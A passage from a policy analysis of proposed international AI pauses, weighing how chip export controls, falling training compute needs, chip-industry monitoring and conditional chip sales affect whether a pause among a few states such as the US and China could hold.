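Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote one of the most detailed drafts. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The draft assumes that the US and China together have enough influence to bring in nearly every other state and suppress AI projects in the rest. Their influence would have to remain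 sufficient until people learn how to make very powerful AI safe, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposes a global moratorium and borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. It describes the builders of such systems as "a few" companies.

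In his January 2025 essay, Amodei argues for chip controls but not for a pause, and assumes that AI smarter than almost all humans will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He told ChinaTalk that if the controls helped put American companies two years ahead, they could use six months of that lead to make their systems safe. He accepted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years but called that "almost irrelevant", because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest.

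Amodei has since moved closer to proposing a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones where possible. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and he wants the US to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

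Others combine the same two aims. A report by the Washington think tank IFP cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the report, recommends extending the American lead over China to gain time and strengthen the US position in negotiations.

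These plans require the group of states to stay small for anywhere from a year or two to several decades. Amodei's 2025 argument requires China to be outside the group, while Scher and colleagues' plan requires it to be a founding member.

### The erosion argument

Applied to a pause, the critics' case against denial has three steps:

1. The members refuse to sell a state chips and chipmaking machines, so it builds its own industry.
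2. The industry lets a new state build frontier AI, or it frees a state that could already do so from its foreign suppliers.
3. The pause then depends on that state's consent, and the members can no longer enforce it by withholding supply.

There is good evidence that countries denied a technology try to build their own industry, but much weaker evidence that they succeed. Chinese firms did more research after the 2007 American export rule, and Chinese toolmakers gained customers after 2019. But Soviet computing never reached competitive scale, and India needed two decades to make one rocket engine.

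This record is less reassuring for a pause than for a trade policy, because a single exception could undermine a pause. A government determined to build one very powerful AI system might also accept very low yields and enormous costs. It would still need tens of thousands of chips or more, so producing a few demonstration chips would not be enough, but repeat production might be.

The second step is different for China because it is already one of the few states that can build advanced AI. Amodei estimated that the model DeepSeek released in December 2024 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips, so a domestic chip industry would matter to China mainly for independence from foreign suppliers, though it would also allow more and larger training runs.

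For the same reason, the first half of the third step adds little in China's case. Any serious pause already needs Beijing's consent. The members would lose leverage, but it is easy to overrate how much they have. In the nuclear cases, American pressure worked mainly on governments that relied on the United States for protection, such as Taiwan's and South Korea's, and China's government does not. Besides giving Washington leverage, a chip shortage limits what Chinese companies can train, whether or not Beijing agrees to anything. Independence would remove that limit too.

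An additional capable state would be a more serious problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each state the pause depends on has a 3% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The pause then has a 54% chance of lasting ten years if it depends on two states, and a 40% chance if it depends on three.

### Which other states could follow

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany have the best engineers for building an independent industry, but the controls depend on their companies. Without these five countries, the states in a pause would have little control over supply from the start.

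India is probably the most plausible newcomer among the rest. It has a large market, many chip designers and decades of practice assembling supercomputers from foreign processors. But it still has no factory for advanced chips, and its experience with rocket engines suggests mastering the hardest machines would take a long time.

Russia has capable scientists and a strong motive, but its firms lost revenue when sanctions cut off their imports, and Russian competitors did not fill the gap. The Gulf monarchies can afford large data centres but have few of the engineers needed to develop replacements for imported chips. North Korea and Iran have accepted great hardship for their nuclear programmes, but those programmes did not require anything as complex as an EUV machine.

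None of these states is likely to build an independent advanced chip industry within ten years, but a China with its own industry could sell them chips. India similarly got around earlier refusals by buying British processors for its supercomputers and nuclear technology from the Soviet Union. The possibility of such sales makes it more valuable to include China in the pause, because China would then have reason to restrict them itself.

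### How long control over supply would last

If a pause must last ten years and a denied state needs eight to make enough chips on its own, the small-club premise fails in year eight, because the members can no longer hold the state back by withholding chips. For the last two years they would have to rely on the state's consent, sanctions or force. The table varies both numbers and shows the years in which withholding chips would no longer work.

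| Years until independent production | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 30-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The best reply to the erosion argument is in the column for the two-year pause. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would do most of the good, it doesn't matter that denial might create an independent industry in the 2030s. The reply fails for a thirty-year pause, because even an industry that took twenty years to become independent would do so before the pause ended.

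A ten-year pause is close to the longest that denial could hold China back. Forecasters expect Chinese immersion machines capable of making 7 nm chips to be in large-scale use around 2035, eight years into a pause that began in 2027. Chinese EUV machines would probably arrive after that pause had ended. China began this work years ago, so the same denial would give less protection to a pause that started later.

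Nobody knows in advance which column applies. Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a long halt because experts disagree so much about how hard the safety problem is. Delay could still help a long pause if members used the early years to set up inspections and other enforcement that does not depend on supply.

### Falling compute needs

The eight-year figure in the example holds only if the state always needs the same number of chips. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that the factor was about four. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about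 seven.

This brings the date of useful production forward. If output and efficiency both grow at steady rates,

years needed = log(1 / share) / log(output growth × efficiency growth)

where share is the fraction of the required chips that the state can make today. Suppose it can make 1/256 of them and doubles its output every year. Without any gain in efficiency it needs eight years. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, it needs about three. If the pause slows the improvement to 1.5-fold, it needs about five.

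If training efficiency tripled each year, then after about four years China's present chip output, which is 1–2% of the US-led total, could do as much training as the whole US-led output can do today. In a pause, the leaders would no longer be using the same efficiency gains to stay ahead.

Even if denial worked perfectly, an agreement among few states could stop being enough as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a model. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that now requires 100,000 chips could be trained in the same time on 16 chips after eight years. The draft agreement lets anyone keep that many unmonitored. Reaching that point would take a little over six years at a fourfold annual improvement and about 22 years at 1.5-fold. Better algorithms are therefore probably a greater threat to a long pause than Chinese lithography.

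Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms for this reason. They admit that, on present trends, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A research ban would apply only to members, although outsiders would probably progress more slowly with fewer chips to experiment on. None of these rates is certain to continue for a decade.

Denial may encourage more efficient training. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be accelerating Chinese AI, because engineers have found better ways to use the chips they have. Amodei replies that DeepSeek's costs were roughly on the existing trend and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. He is probably right about the trend, since DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips and was not especially short of them, but a company with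 far fewer might behave differently.

AI could also speed up parts of the work of building chipmaking machines. This might include some physical experiments, if automated laboratories can run them faster, as AI Futures Project suggests. Suppose AI can do half the work of an eight-year programme three times as fast. The programme would then take five years and four months. Even with better AI, it would take at least four years, because the other half of the work would not speed up. A pause would not prevent this speed-up, because the draft agreement lets people keep using existing AI systems.

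### Monitoring an independent industry

To verify a pause, inspectors need to know how many AI chips exist and where they are. The allied supply chain makes this easier because only a few companies supply the chipmaking machines, and inspectors can use their sales and service records to estimate how much each factory can produce. When American officials suspected in 2026 that an EUV machine had reached China, ASML could list every one it had in service, but no foreign company will have such a list of machines made in China.

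Foreign suppliers also see what happens inside the factories. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the 2022 rules "drastically reduced" what the main foreign companies know about Chinese chipmaking, because American firms had to withdraw their staff. Denial therefore makes an industry harder to monitor long before it becomes independent.

Secrecy adds to the problem. AI Futures Project suggests that the export controls and heavy state involvement have pushed Huawei's lithography work into opaque networks of subsidiaries. It could not even confirm the founding date of Yuliangsheng, which makes the immersion machine that SMIC has been testing.

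Small errors in counting AI chips would matter. If foreign analysts missed 10% of the 800,000 that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025, they would miss 80,000, more than DeepSeek is thought to have had when it trained its best-known models. Scher and colleagues also want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that show what the chips are doing. The US can require Nvidia to install them, but only China can require Huawei to do so.

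If China were a member, inspectors could visit its factories, and much of this disadvantage would disappear. Advanced chip factories are also huge and use a lot of power, so they are far harder to hide than a workshop full of centrifuges. The difficulty is greatest with a state that stays outside or leaves. IFP recommends that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures now. This seems wise because an industry's early records may be impossible to reconstruct later.

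Denial also makes monitoring harder, because smuggled chips go to buyers with strong reasons to hide them, while a legal sale at least leaves a record.

### Selling chips, with and without conditions

Unrestricted sales would not keep the number of capable states small either. They might delay a buyer in building its own industry, but they would give it the capability at once. According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* in AI Frontiers, Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, which is on the scale that Amodei thought very powerful AI would require. The seller cannot easily get the chips back if the buyer later rejects a pause, just as Canada could not take back the reactor that made India's first plutonium.

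Conditional supply is a possible compromise. The members sell chips, or access to them, for as long as the buyer keeps to agreed limits, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. The buyer then has less reason to build its own industry and something to lose if it cheats. Scher and colleagues propose a version of this, offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to states that join. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would help enforce such terms. According to Chatham House, it would require companies to check that their AI chips remain in authorised places.

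AI Frontiers proposes letting the quality of exported chips rise with the quality of China's own, so that the US keeps a fixed advantage in computing power. This would also deprive Chinese chipmakers of the protected market that denial gives them. But the US would need to limit the number of chips exported too, because enough H200s can make up for not having Nvidia's newest chips.

The conditions Washington has set were mostly about money, and such conditions do not restrict what the buyer trains. Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* that in August 2025 Washington let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. President Trump had first asked for 20%.

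Renting out chips would suit a pause better than selling them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres worried him less than exports, because the owner can cut off access instantly. He still wanted to eventually stop large-scale use, and he noted that the customer keeps any model it has already trained. The owner could also watch for very large training runs. The American rule of November 2026 restricts this kind of renting. That may make sense in a race, but it would remove one of the easiest forms of supply to monitor and withdraw.

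Conditional supply also requires a willing buyer. Reported orders suggest that Chinese companies want the chips on offer, although The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) claims that China does not. The reluctance seems to come mainly from Beijing, which would rather have a domestic industry.

Refusing to sell a country technology can also make it harder to get that country to agree to a pause. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. One Chinese commentator objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The ministry would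 probably have criticised any such essay, but the commentator's objection has force, because a government has little reason to join a slowdown that keeps it in second place.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently behind, and want the US to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual one. This would work only if Washington were willing to ease its chip controls once Beijing agreed. If Washington intends to keep the controls whatever Beijing does, they still limit China's supply of chips but are useless for bargaining. China can make its own threats, such as withholding rare-earth magnets, which Triolo points out are used in American missile guidance systems.

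The controls have not prevented talks. Less than two weeks after the ministry's criticism, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. However, a pause would be much harder to agree on than talks.

Conditional supply will probably work better with states that have not yet started an advanced chip industry. India once chose an American reactor because the loan was cheap, although the reactor left it dependent on American fuel. A similar offer of computing power might persuade India or the Gulf states not to spend tens of billions on factories. The offer may be too late for China, because it has already paid for much of its industry and has seen how quickly the United States can change the terms.
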